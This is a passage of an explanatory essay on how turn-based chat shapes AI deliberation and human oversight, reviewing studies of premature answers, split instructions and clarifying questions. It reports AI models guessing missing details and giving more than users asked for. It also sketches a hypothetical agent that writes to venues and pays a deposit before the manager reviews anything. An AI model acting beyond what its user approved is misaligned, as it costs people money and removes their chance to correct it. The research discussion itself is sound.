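# How the turn-based chat format shapes deliberation, oversight and agent behavior

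## What the turn-based chat format is and what it leaves out

Turn-based chat is the form in which most people use AI models. A person sends a message, the model produces one reply, and nothing more happens until the person writes again. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chat program that played a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed. He was dismayed to find that people readily credited it with understanding. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) traces a line from ELIZA to ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 made conversation the standard way to use AI. By late 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users.

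A turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one side. In turn-based chat, the two sides alternate, and neither takes in anything new until the other finishes or someone stops it.

Critics often say that this arrangement encourages premature answers, meaning full, finished-sounding answers that a model gives before it has information that would change them. They also say that it limits how well people can check what the model has done. Both criticisms are hard to test because the effects of chat are difficult to separate from those of the model's training, the product's features, and what people are used to typing.

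### How a turn works

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how a program sends the model a list of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. By default the service keeps nothing between requests, so the program resends the whole conversation each time, with the newest message at the end. The programmer can also write the assistant's earlier messages, and the model will continue from them. OpenAI likewise describes each text request to its models as "independent and stateless". Both companies offer ways to store the history on their servers, which saves the programmer some work but doesn't make the model run between messages.

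Once the request arrives, the model may reason before it answers, and this reasoning is usually hidden from the reader. In one of Anthropic's examples, the visible reply to a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant is the letter C. Anthropic charges for 32 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) because hidden reasoning counts as output. The reasoning field in the response is empty unless the request specifies a summary. After replying, the model ends its turn and the exchange is over.

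The turn-based format leaves room for deliberation, since a model can reason at length before it starts its reply, but it can't learn anything from the person while it reasons. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026), which announces a model without fixed turns, says that a turn-based model perceives nothing while the user is still typing and that its perception "freezes" while it generates. The company has an obvious interest in making turns look bad, but this description fits the developer documentation.

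### One vague request

Suppose a manager types "plan my team's offsite" and presses send. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the model needs in order to do what the manager wants. It doesn't give the number of people, the budget, or whether the purpose is to settle next year's strategy or to let colleagues who have only met on video calls spend time together. The format allows the model to reply with a clarifying question, which asks what the person wants before the model answers or acts. The model could also guess the missing details and return a two-day itinerary. If the missing facts would have changed the plan, that itinerary is a premature answer, even if it looks sensible.

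A human colleague could interrupt the manager to ask whether the contractors are invited. She could also say she'll think about it and come back the next day, having remembered that half the team has small children, or she could ask whoever organized last year's. A model in a plain chat can't interrupt, because it receives the message only once it is complete, and it can't come back the next day, because nothing runs until the manager writes again. It can suggest that the manager consult someone but can't do the consulting itself. Developers can get around some of these defaults with tools, timers and background jobs.

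Psychologists were studying why the colleague's options matter long before chatbots became common. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts from common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. People add to it by "grounding" what they say, which means working together until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she says no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan hasn't managed to ask his question until Barbara has checked what he said and he has confirmed it.

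Listeners commonly signal that they understand by nodding or saying "uh huh", by visibly continuing to pay attention, or by giving a reply that fits what was said. Plain chat keeps only the last of these, so the manager doesn't find out that the model assumed twelve people and a nearby train station until reading the itinerary.

The manager's vagueness is understandable. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimize the work they do together in a conversation, and that saying something incomplete and letting the listener help often takes less effort than composing a perfect request. "Plan my team's offsite" works well with a colleague who can ask "the whole team?" within a second. It works less well when each clarification takes another message and another wait.

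Clark and Brennan's chapter also compares media by what they permit and what they make difficult, and the comparison has conflicting implications for chat. Where changing speakers takes more effort, as in letters and email, people "try to do more within a turn". That supports the first criticism, since it predicts long, complete replies and few small checks. But letters and email also make it easier to delay. Face to face, a long pause is awkward, so people speak before they have worked out what they want to say, while a letter writer can take all afternoon. AI chat is close to email in this respect (though people do sit and wait for replies), so the format ought to make careful answers easier. The analogy is imperfect, though, because Clark and Brennan describe people who feel the effort of communicating, and a language model doesn't get tired of exchanging messages. If it packs everything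 into one reply, the reason is probably its training or a choice by the company that deployed it.

Chat also differs from human conversation in who controls the length of a turn. Drawing on earlier research on conversation, Clark and Krych (2004) write that the current speaker and the potential next speakers jointly determine how long a turn lasts and what shape it takes. For example, a speaker may stop sooner if the listener looks bored. In chat, the model alone determines the length of its reply, unless the person presses stop.

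### When one turn holds many actions

An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running code or sending messages. This needs only a small change to the mechanics of chat. The model's output contains a request to use a tool. The surrounding program runs the tool and sends back the result along with the conversation so far, and the model continues. This repeats until the model ends its turn. An agent does take in new information as it works, but that information comes from its tools. Given the offsite request, it might read the team's calendars, compare forty venues, write to six of them and put down a deposit before the manager sees a finished reply.

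Such a turn can last seconds or hours. The word causes some confusion because engineers often count each pass through the loop as a turn. *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent*, a 2026 news digest, describes a benchmark of office work called AA-Briefcase that allows a model up to 500 "turns" per task. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged around 24 minutes per task. A person waiting for the result would count the whole task as one turn.

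Some designers think that turn-taking has ended by this stage. Nielsen's *Slow AI* (2025) compares agents that run for hours or days to the batch processing of early computing, and warns that people forget the context of a job while they wait. It recommends clarifying the task at the start and building in checkpoints. AI Guild Blue's *Stop Designing the Chat Box* (2026) reports that Nielsen sorted AI products into three styles in October 2026. In turn-taking, "user and computer wait for each other". Task agents go away to work and come back when they are done. Always-on agents, like the Dots that OpenAI launched in September 2026, act without waiting for the user.

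The third style is different, but a task agent keeps the feature of chat that causes the trouble. The person specifies the job, hears nothing decisive until the end and then receives something that looks finished. The difference is that a wrong guess in a chat reply wastes two minutes of the manager's reading time, while one in an agent's turn may waste a day and a non-refundable deposit.

### When a person can step in

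In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles a person can have in an AI system's operation. The person is a "gate" if the system can't produce its output without their contribution, and a "switch" if the system runs by default but they can stop or change it. An approval prompt, which asks a person to allow an agent's next action before it happens, makes that person a gate. Baum and Laux don't think being a gate amounts to oversight on its own, because someone who clicks "approve" every time without judging anything is necessary to the process but isn't supervising it.

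They then distinguish three timings, which the offsite can illustrate:

- Synchronous oversight means watching the system as it works, with the power to step in at once. The manager sees the agent drafting an email to a venue with no wheelchair access and stops it.
- Asynchronous oversight means reviewing the work later, from reports, logs or results. The manager reads the log on Friday, finds the mistake and changes the instructions for next time.
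- Anticipatory oversight means setting limits in advance. The manager rules out any contract and any spending above $500 before the agent starts, then revises those limits in the light of what it does.

Baum and Laux distinguish synchronous from asynchronous review by whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect. If the agent prepares a booking overnight and the manager reviews it in the morning before anything goes out, they class the review as synchronous "with latency". Ordinary usage calls any later review asynchronous, whether or not the mistake can still be prevented.

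An ordinary chat reply does fairly well by this test, because the itinerary changes nothing until the manager acts on it. The worry about checking is therefore most serious for agents. Researchers differ on what should replace live supervision of them. Baum and Laux suggest that agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to catch errors as they happen or afterwards, and that limits set in advance may hold up better. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, expect later review to become more common because it is easier to scale, though both views are forecasts.

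Another response is mixed-initiative design, in which either the person or the system can start, redirect or pause the work. The agent might stop after drawing up a shortlist, or the manager might move the whole thing to June halfway through. Chat allows a weak form of this, since either side can change direction when its turn comes. More contact isn't automatically better, however. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports on a study in which people thought aloud while trying out agents. Participants generally completed the tasks, which were deliberately simple, but the study found that the agents didn't adapt to different styles of collaboration and produced an overwhelming amount of communication.

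### The case against chat, and the case for it

Ghosh and colleagues make the broadest case against chat interfaces. A chatbot typically returns one apparently comprehensive response, which hides the choices behind it and leaves the user to contest it. Older tools exposed more of the intermediate steps. A spreadsheet shows its formulas, and a search engine returns sources that the reader has to compare. The argument is good, but much of it isn't about turns, since a search engine also waits for a query, returns a page and waits again. A chatbot could return three different offsite plans in one reply, with the assumptions behind each. Ghosh and colleagues mostly object to the content of the reply, which a company could change while keeping the format.

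*Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, an undated essay by the designer Wattenberger, addresses the chat format more directly. Wattenberger asks ChatGPT to improve a paragraph from *Walden*, then asks for more active language, and has to scroll back and forth line by line to find what changed. Each answer is a separate text, and there is no shared draft that both sides can edit. Chat also forces people to switch between asking and evaluating every few seconds, whereas a painter decides when to step back from the canvas. Long agent turns make this switching less frequent but leave people much more to evaluate at the end.

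The most obvious advantage of chat is that people already know how to use it. Ghosh and colleagues, though critical of chat, acknowledge that people with very different levels of expertise can use it. Chat also leaves a written record. Clark and Brennan count this among the advantages of text, because either partner can reread a message later, and so can a third party. If the offsite goes badly, for example, someone can check who chose the venue. The person can also read slowly and rewrite a request before sending it, which a live conversation doesn't allow.

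The turn-based format also leaves it to the user to start each exchange. Carrigan (2025) imagines the alternative as an all-seeing companion that talks its user through the day. When he put this to Claude, it called this a shift "from tool to companion". A chatbot's reply is only weak evidence, but Carrigan's worry doesn't depend on it, because a system that acts only when someone writes to it is easy to leave alone.

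### Four possible causes

If the manager gets a confident itinerary built on guesses, at least four things could be responsible.

The turn-based format is one reason a model might not ask a clarifying question. The model can't interrupt a user mid-sentence with a quick "the whole team?", so every question takes a full exchange. But the format does allow questions, so it can't by itself explain why a model doesn't ask one.

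Training also matters, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the format. A 2025 version of Anthropic's developer documentation describes the company's models as trained to operate on alternating user and assistant turns. If a model handles interruptions badly, the reason may be that interruptions are hard or that its training included few of them.

The chat window is also a product design choice. Yocco (2026), in *Matching AI Modality To User Intent*, criticizes "conversational tunnel vision", the tendency of designers to put every AI capability into a chat window because language models learned from dialogue. An AI tool for planning offsites could instead open with a short form for headcount, budget and dates. The form would remove most of the vagueness from the request without changing the model, and the user and model would still take turns.

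The last is the user. Smashing Magazine's *Design Patterns For AI Interfaces* (2025) reports that people in usability tests struggle to put their intent into words and often spend 30 to 60 seconds typing and retyping one input. Someone who finds that tedious will send a shorter message, and may well prefer getting a rough plan right away to answering three questions first.

A single bad itinerary isn't enough to tell these apart. We need comparisons that change only one thing, such as giving the same model the same facts in one message and then spread over several.

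## The split-instruction experiment: do models answer before they know enough?

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They compared giving a model complete instructions in a single message with splitting the same instructions into pieces and revealing them one message at a time. Every model did worse on every task when the instructions were split. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, according to *Lost in Conversation*, Microsoft's web page for the paper's code.

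The study's scores are out of date because the newest models it tested are from the spring of 2025. But researchers in 2026 have used its design to test newer models and to challenge the paper's explanation.

### Splitting a problem into pieces

One of the problems comes from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. This means 8 melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

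The split version has five pieces, which the paper calls shards:

1. How long will it be before Jay is ready?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, the problem looks complete. Making 60 snowballs at 20 an hour takes 3 hours, and melting has not been mentioned yet. A model that answers "3 hours" at this point has done the arithmetic correctly but answered too early. When the fifth piece introduces melting, the model has to discard that answer and work out the correct one, 5 hours.

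A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It always opens with the question, then reveals at most one piece of information per message, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. If the tested model asks whether any snowballs get lost, for example, the simulator can reply with the piece about melting. Nobody tells the tested model that the request is incomplete. When the researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand, they found simulation errors in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

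The simulator keeps supplying pieces whatever the model does, so a model that just replied "go on" each time would lose nothing, though a real user might lose patience. Each conversation is scored on the best answer the model gives at any point, so a model that answers 3 and later corrects it to 5 gets full marks. The experiment therefore measures whether models recover from premature answers, without penalizing the premature answers themselves.

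The six tasks are solving maths problems, writing Python functions, writing database queries, composing commands for other software (which the paper calls "actions"), captioning tables and summarizing documents. Answers to the first four are either right or wrong. Captions and summaries get a score from 0 to 100.

### Five ways to deliver the same facts

A model might do worse in a split conversation because of the turns, because of the new wording, or because it forgets earlier messages. Laban and colleagues used five conditions to separate these possibilities. The scores below are averages over the four right-or-wrong tasks.

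| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a bulleted list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Sharded | One new piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Recap | The sharded conversation, then a message restating every piece | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Snowball | One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |

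The concatenated condition controls for wording. Across all 15 models, scores in this condition were 95.1% of those with the full instruction, so rewording explains little of the drop. Some of that agreement arises because the researchers discarded instructions whose bulleted version scored below 80% of the original.

The request for an answer is also more explicit in the bulleted version, which opens with an instruction to carry out the task taking every point into account. The last message of a split conversation may be just the remark about melting, and the model has to infer that it should answer the opening question again. The two versions therefore differ in slightly more than the number of turns.

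The snowball condition tests for forgetting by repeating all the earlier instructions in each new message. This recovered about 6 of the 34 points GPT-4o had lost, which suggests that forgetting isn't the main problem.

The recap condition did better, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the bulleted list. The last message held the same facts, so something in the earlier conversation was lowering its score. Recap also gives the model an extra attempt, which probably accounts for some of its gain. It isn't a realistic remedy, because in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

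The researchers also tried a seventh task, translating a ten-sentence German document that arrived two sentences at a time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they saw the whole document at once. The models can add each new sentence to the end of the existing translation, whereas the melting changes Jay's whole answer. This suggests that taking turns does little harm when each turn is a separate job, and that problems arise when a later message changes what the earlier answer should have been.

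In a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less consistent when the researchers split an instruction across even two messages. In the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) caution that these instructions were more complex than average, so even half of one contained a lot of information.

### Aptitude and unreliability

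Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of the main conditions. If $S_1, \ldots, S_N$ are the scores from those runs, the paper defines average performance, aptitude and unreliability as:

$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is roughly the model's score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its scores on a good run and a bad one. Suppose a model solves Jay's problem in seven runs out of ten, scoring 100 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. Its average is 70, and its aptitude and unreliability are both 100, which means it can solve the problem but someone who asks only once can't count on a correct answer.

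Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that models keep most of their ability in conversation but become much less reliable.

I would put less weight on this distinction than the paper does, at least for tasks with right or wrong answers. With ten runs, about two correct answers are enough for an aptitude score of 100. A model that went from ten correct runs to three would show no loss of aptitude, even though most of its users would now get a wrong answer.

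Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, doesn't solve the problem either. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8, but in split conversations it stayed near 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. The researchers' explanation is that a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

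### Why the drop is both 25 points and 39%

The paper reports that performance fell from 90% to 65%, and also that the average drop was 39%. These figures seem inconsistent, since a fall from 90% to 65% is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score.

The researchers calculated the percentage fall in score separately for each model and task, and the 39% is the average across the 15 models. GPT-4o's maths score fell 26 points, from 93.8 to 67.9, which is a 28% drop. Its captions score fell 22 points, from 42.1 to 20.5, which is a 51% drop. Tasks with low starting scores push the average up because losing a similar number of points is a larger percentage fall.

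The 90 and the 65 must describe a narrower set of results, because no model in the paper averages 90 over all six tasks, even with full instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest, at about 78. Several models do pass 90 on the four right-or-wrong tasks, so the figure probably refers to something like those, but Laban and colleagues don't say. The 39% is easier to reproduce, but it doesn't mean that 39 of every 100 answers went from right to wrong.

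### Does answering early cause the failure?

On database queries and actions, models usually attempted a full answer after the first message, when they couldn't have known enough. On Python and maths, the timing varied, so the researchers could compare early answers with late ones.

| When the first full answer came | Average score |
|---|---|
| First 20% of the conversation | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
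| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

Laban and colleagues suggest that a model fills the gaps in an early answer with assumptions and then builds later answers on them. Consistent with this, correct Python programs averaged 850 characters when the instructions were split across a conversation, compared with 668 when the instructions were given in full. The models seem to have patched old drafts when they should have started again.

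Still, the table only shows a correlation, because nobody made the models answer early or late. Jay's problem, for example, looks complete before it is, which makes an early answer more likely, and it also contains a detail that is easy to mishandle. Problems like this could produce both early answers and low scores even if waiting made no difference.

The rules of the simulation may also contribute, because a conversation stops as soon as the model gets the right answer. If the researchers measured "early" against the number of turns that took place, every conversation with a correct first answer would fall into the last group and automatically raise its average. The researchers don't say whether they used that number or the number of turns available. On the other hand, a model that answers early gets more attempts, which should help it.

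The pattern isn't steady for every model, either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when its first answer came in the fourth group and 50.2 when it came in the last.

The closest the paper comes to changing the timing is an experiment with GPT-4o's instructions. The researchers told it that users might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification. Its average rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with a gain on Python and a loss on actions. So permission to ask wasn't enough, although the result doesn't tell us how a model would do if it really did wait. (Tests of clarifying questions themselves come in the next section.)

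Reasoning before answering didn't help much. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39% of their scores, about the same as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and the researchers think longer replies contain more assumptions. It makes sense that reasoning doesn't help with the first four pieces of Jay's problem, since the model can't work out from them that the snowballs melt. But it should help after the fifth piece, when the model has everything it needs.

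A newer reasoning model does show some of that benefit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested DeepSeek V3.2-Thinking on the same tasks. It kept about 80% of its score on Python and 84% on maths, but only 46% on both database queries and actions, the two tasks on which the 2025 models tended to answer straight away.

### Results on newer models

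Laban and his team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. The newer comparison seems to use the bulleted list as its baseline instead of the original instruction, so the true improvement may be smaller.

Liu and colleagues got a worse result for GPT-5.2, whose average score across the four right-or-wrong tasks fell from about 91 to 48.5. They give the starting average as 92.7, but the four scores they list average 91.1. GPT-5.2 lost more than half its score on the Python task, so the two tests give quite different results for how newer models handle code. Differences in models and settings might explain this.

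The most useful comparison across generations comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, because they ran old and new models under the same conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gaps between full and split instructions were:

- GPT-5.6 Luna: .137
- Grok 4.5: .164
- GPT-4o: .193
- DeepSeek V3.2: .211
- Qwen3-14B: .224

GPT-5.6 Luna lost less than GPT-4o, but still lost almost 14 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the original 2025 study, because Li and colleagues score only the last answer and the original study scores the best one. GPT-4o's gap over the same six tasks was about 28 points in the original study and 19 in Li and colleagues' study.

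The effect also appears, in a smaller form, outside the original tasks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split each of 750 trivia-style questions that require several facts, and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores fell by 17% when the models had no access to documents, and by 11.7% when a search system fetched documents using everything the user had said so far. Unreliability rose by 47%.

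Handa and Azad found that some of this loss comes from rewording the clues in conversational language. A user might say that a show "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", which is a natural way to talk but can be a poor search query. For some search systems, much of the drop appeared even when all the reworded clues arrived in one message. A company could fix that part by improving the search, without changing the model or the chat.

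Models do much better on some multi-turn tests. *CAPITU* (2026) tests whether models writing in Brazilian Portuguese can follow instructions that accumulate over three turns. Gemini 3 Pro followed all of them in 95% of conversations and GPT-5 in 90%, while one large Qwen3 model did so in only 64%. The best models can evidently keep track of a growing list of rules, but that may be easier than discovering that an earlier answer rested on a wrong assumption.

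Two other studies report drops that are harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions instead of a simulated user. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but the follow-up is a different question and may be harder. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests agents on a series of requests, and Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. *ToolTurns* warns that its scoring may penalize agents for reusing information they found earlier, so the decline can't be attributed to the conversation alone.

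None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. It's also unclear how much of ordinary chat resembles the split-instruction test. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a language model to classify messages from real conversations and found that 36.4% were largely self-contained, so there may be no earlier answer to revise in those cases.

### Erasing the model's earlier replies

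If early answers mislead the model later, removing them should help. To test this, Li and colleagues took finished split conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write its last answer again. In Jay's case, the model would see all five facts but not its earlier answer of "3 hours".

Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577. This gain is about a seventh of the average gap between full and split instructions. On this evidence, the model's own words affect its later answers but account for only a small part of the drop.

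However, the effect differed widely from this average across tasks and models. Erasing earlier replies raised scores on actions by .223 and lowered them on Python by .133, probably because half-finished code is often a useful draft, while a wrong command is mostly a distraction. DeepSeek V3.2 scored .149 lower overall without its earlier replies. On tasks graded right or wrong, erasing the replies turned 51% of failed conversations into successes and 15% of successful ones into failures.

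Shorter histories don't explain the gain. On a subset of conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until the text was as long as the original reply, and the gain was almost the same.

They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had hurt the result. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the score. But a model may do better by luck when it answers again, especially when the researchers have picked out its failures. So for 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations, they compared edited replays with unedited ones. The edited replays scored .085 higher on average. Of 219 edits, 57 helped, 35 hurt and the rest made no difference.

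The harmful replies weren't concentrated at the start of the conversation. Replacing an earlier reply helped only slightly more often than replacing a later one. If premature first answers were the main problem, I would expect a larger difference.

The test could underestimate the effect because the user's messages stay fixed, even though some of them responded to what the model originally said. For example, if the model had asked a yes-or-no question, the user's "yes" now follows "Acknowledged" and means very little.

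### Are the simulated users to blame?

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the interaction between the user and the model. The simulated user is passive, so if the model answers "3 hours", the user doesn't object and just mentions the melting. The model may then treat its answer as accepted and the melting as added detail. They also argue that guessing early is a reasonable strategy for a model whose training rewards helpful replies and penalizes evasive ones (discussed in the section on training).

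They put the argument in a formula. Let $C$ be the conversation so far, $I$ what the user wants and $R$ the model's response:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

For each request the user might be making, the formula multiplies the chance that the model gives this response to that request by the chance that it reads the conversation as that request, then adds up the results. Liu and colleagues claim that models stay good at the first part, doing the task, but get worse at the second, working out what the task is.

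To test this, they added a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The model doing the task then works from that request. The rewriter follows a short list of rules, which another model drew up by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions. One rule is to keep the facts the user gave and ignore the AI's guesses.

This raised GPT-5.2 from 48.5 to 72.6 and GPT-4o-mini from 53.6 to 73.9, recovering more than half of what each had lost. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini only to 54.7, and a system for storing and retrieving facts raised it only to 56.5, so again forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

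These results support the claim that models misread what the user wants. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the information needed to understand the user is missing from the conversation. I don't think their evidence supports this. By the last message, a split conversation contains every fact in the original instruction, and the rewriter recovered the task from that same conversation with the help of some general rules. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also reports that training models on split instructions recovered 75% to 100% of the gap. (They also say that models suffer a nearly constant degradation of about 60%, but that figure matches the share of the score that models kept in the 2025 study. The share they lost was about 39%.)

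They have a point about passive users. A real person who hears "3 hours" might well say "no, some of them melt", and the simulator rarely made corrections like this, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge. Laban and colleagues still expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, because the simulator never gives up and always supplies every fact. In an experiment they cite, people who had to convey a complete instruction through chat included all of it only 34% of the time. None of these studies tested the full and split versions with real people, so it's hard to say which effect is larger.

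Models seem to gain more from having the whole task stated in one place than from having their earlier replies erased. Erasing the replies gained about 3 points on average, while restating all the facts in a final message gained 16 or 17, and rewriting the conversation as a single request gained 20 or more. The studies used different models and scoring, so the exact sizes don't mean much, but the difference is large.

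Users can do this themselves. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then pasting the result into a new chat.

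## When models ask a question instead of answering

The split-instruction experiments supplied the missing facts whether or not the model asked for them, but in an ordinary chat the model may have to ask about the melting snowballs. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for such questions in real chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the function of each message.

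People clarified something in about 6% of their messages, and the models did so in about 2%. People also sent 15.6 times as many follow-ups, which build on the previous message by asking for something more.

These ratios compare users with assistants, who have different jobs. "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up, but it's natural for a user to say and odd for an assistant. Comparing the models with people in the assistant's role would be fairer. Shaikh and colleagues also examined MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a human played the assistant, and those humans clarified in 2% of their messages, the same rate as the models. The tasks were different, so this is weak evidence, but the logs don't show that models ask fewer clarifying questions than a person would in their place.

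The human assistants did differ in other ways. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 5% of their messages, compared with 45% for the models, and users sent only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as they did. Rewordings and corrections made up about 7% of users' messages to human assistants and about 23% of their messages to models. Trouble also tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of conversations opened with a rewording or correction, but after one such message the chance of another was 30%. (Some requests are just harder than others, which would produce the same pattern.)

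### What RIFTS measures

To test models directly, Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict what the user would do after seeing the reply, given only the user's message, and kept the messages with its most confident correct predictions. The idea is that a model should ask a question first when a request is so vague that the user will end up correcting any reply.

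The prediction determines what counts as a good response:

- If the user is likely to build on the reply, the model should ask a follow-up question. One such message comes from a powerlifter who is unprepared for a competition a week away.
- If the user is likely to correct the reply or clear something up, the model should ask a clarifying question. "I need to remove a heart" is one of these.
- If the user is likely to do none of these things, the model should just answer. One example asks which of two slogans is better.

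The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from picking one of the three responses at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 27%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 25%.

The models' below-chance score is less bad than it sounds, because it mostly reflects that they answered nearly every message. The benchmark has four groups of messages of about equal size, with corrections and clarifications as separate groups, and only one group calls for a plain answer. A model that never asked anything would therefore score about 25%. The models were right 96% of the time on the plain-answer group and 2% of the time on the others.

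Some of the labels are also debatable. RIFTS labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a clarifying question, but many people who type that would be happy with a list of causes.

When Shaikh and colleagues used their predictor to decide when a small Llama model should ask a question, the model's score rose to 54%. They trained that predictor the same way as the one that selected the test messages, though on different conversations, so the test probably overstates how well it works.

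### When a question is worth asking

One of Shaikh's co-authors, Eric Horvitz, had worked on this problem more than 25 years earlier. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment without asking.

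Let $p$ be the probability that the user has the goal $G$, and let $u$ be the value of each outcome. The expected value of acting is

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act}, G) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act}, \text{not } G)$$

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Doing nothing is best when $p$ is low, and acting is best when $p$ is high, because a question would only delay something the user wants. Asking is usually best when $p$ is in between, because a question is never the best outcome but is rarely a terrible one.

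Setting the values of asking and acting equal gives the probability above which the system should stop asking and act:

$$p^{*} = \frac{L}{L + D}$$

Here $L$ is how much worse an unwanted action is than an unwanted question, and $D$ is how much worse asking is than acting when the user did want the action. If $L$ is nine times $D$, then $p^{*}$ is 0.9, and LookOut should ask unless the probability that the user wants the action is at least 90%. Horvitz points out that these values depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone who is concentrating on other work, so the threshold should be higher in that case.

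In a chat the user has already asked for something, so doing nothing is rarely sensible and the choice is mostly between answering and asking. A simplified model shows what matters. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $w$. The model's best guess is right with probability $p$. A question costs the user $c$, and with probability $r$ it settles the matter, after which the model answers correctly. Otherwise the model is back to its original guess. The two options are worth:

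$$V(\text{answer}) = p - (1-p)w$$

$$V(\text{ask}) = r + (1-r)\,V(\text{answer}) - c$$

Subtracting the first from the second shows that asking pays when

$$r(1-p)(1+w) > c$$

The left side is the chance that the question prevents a mistake, multiplied by the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. With $c = 0.1$ and $r = 1$:

| Situation | $p$ | $w$ | Benefit of asking | Better choice |
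|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request that is almost clear | 0.97 | 1 | 0.06 | Answer |
| A vague request | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | Ask |
| An agent about to do something costly | 0.99 | 20 | 0.21 | Ask |

The model is more confident in the last row than in the first, but it should still ask because a mistake would be so serious. A model that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would get at least one of these cases wrong.

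$r$ is just as important. If questions settled the matter only a fifth of the time, the benefit in the second row would fall to 0.08 and the model should answer instead of asking. A model can lower $r$ by asking about the wrong thing, stopping too soon or misreading the reply, and several benchmarks from 2026 try to measure these failures separately.

### How rarely models ask

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed information from complete requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant. In one version they obscured what the user wanted done but kept the details. In another they also removed details, so a request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications became "Help me work on this article". The table shows how often models responded with a question.

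| Model | Goal unclear | Goal and details unclear | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
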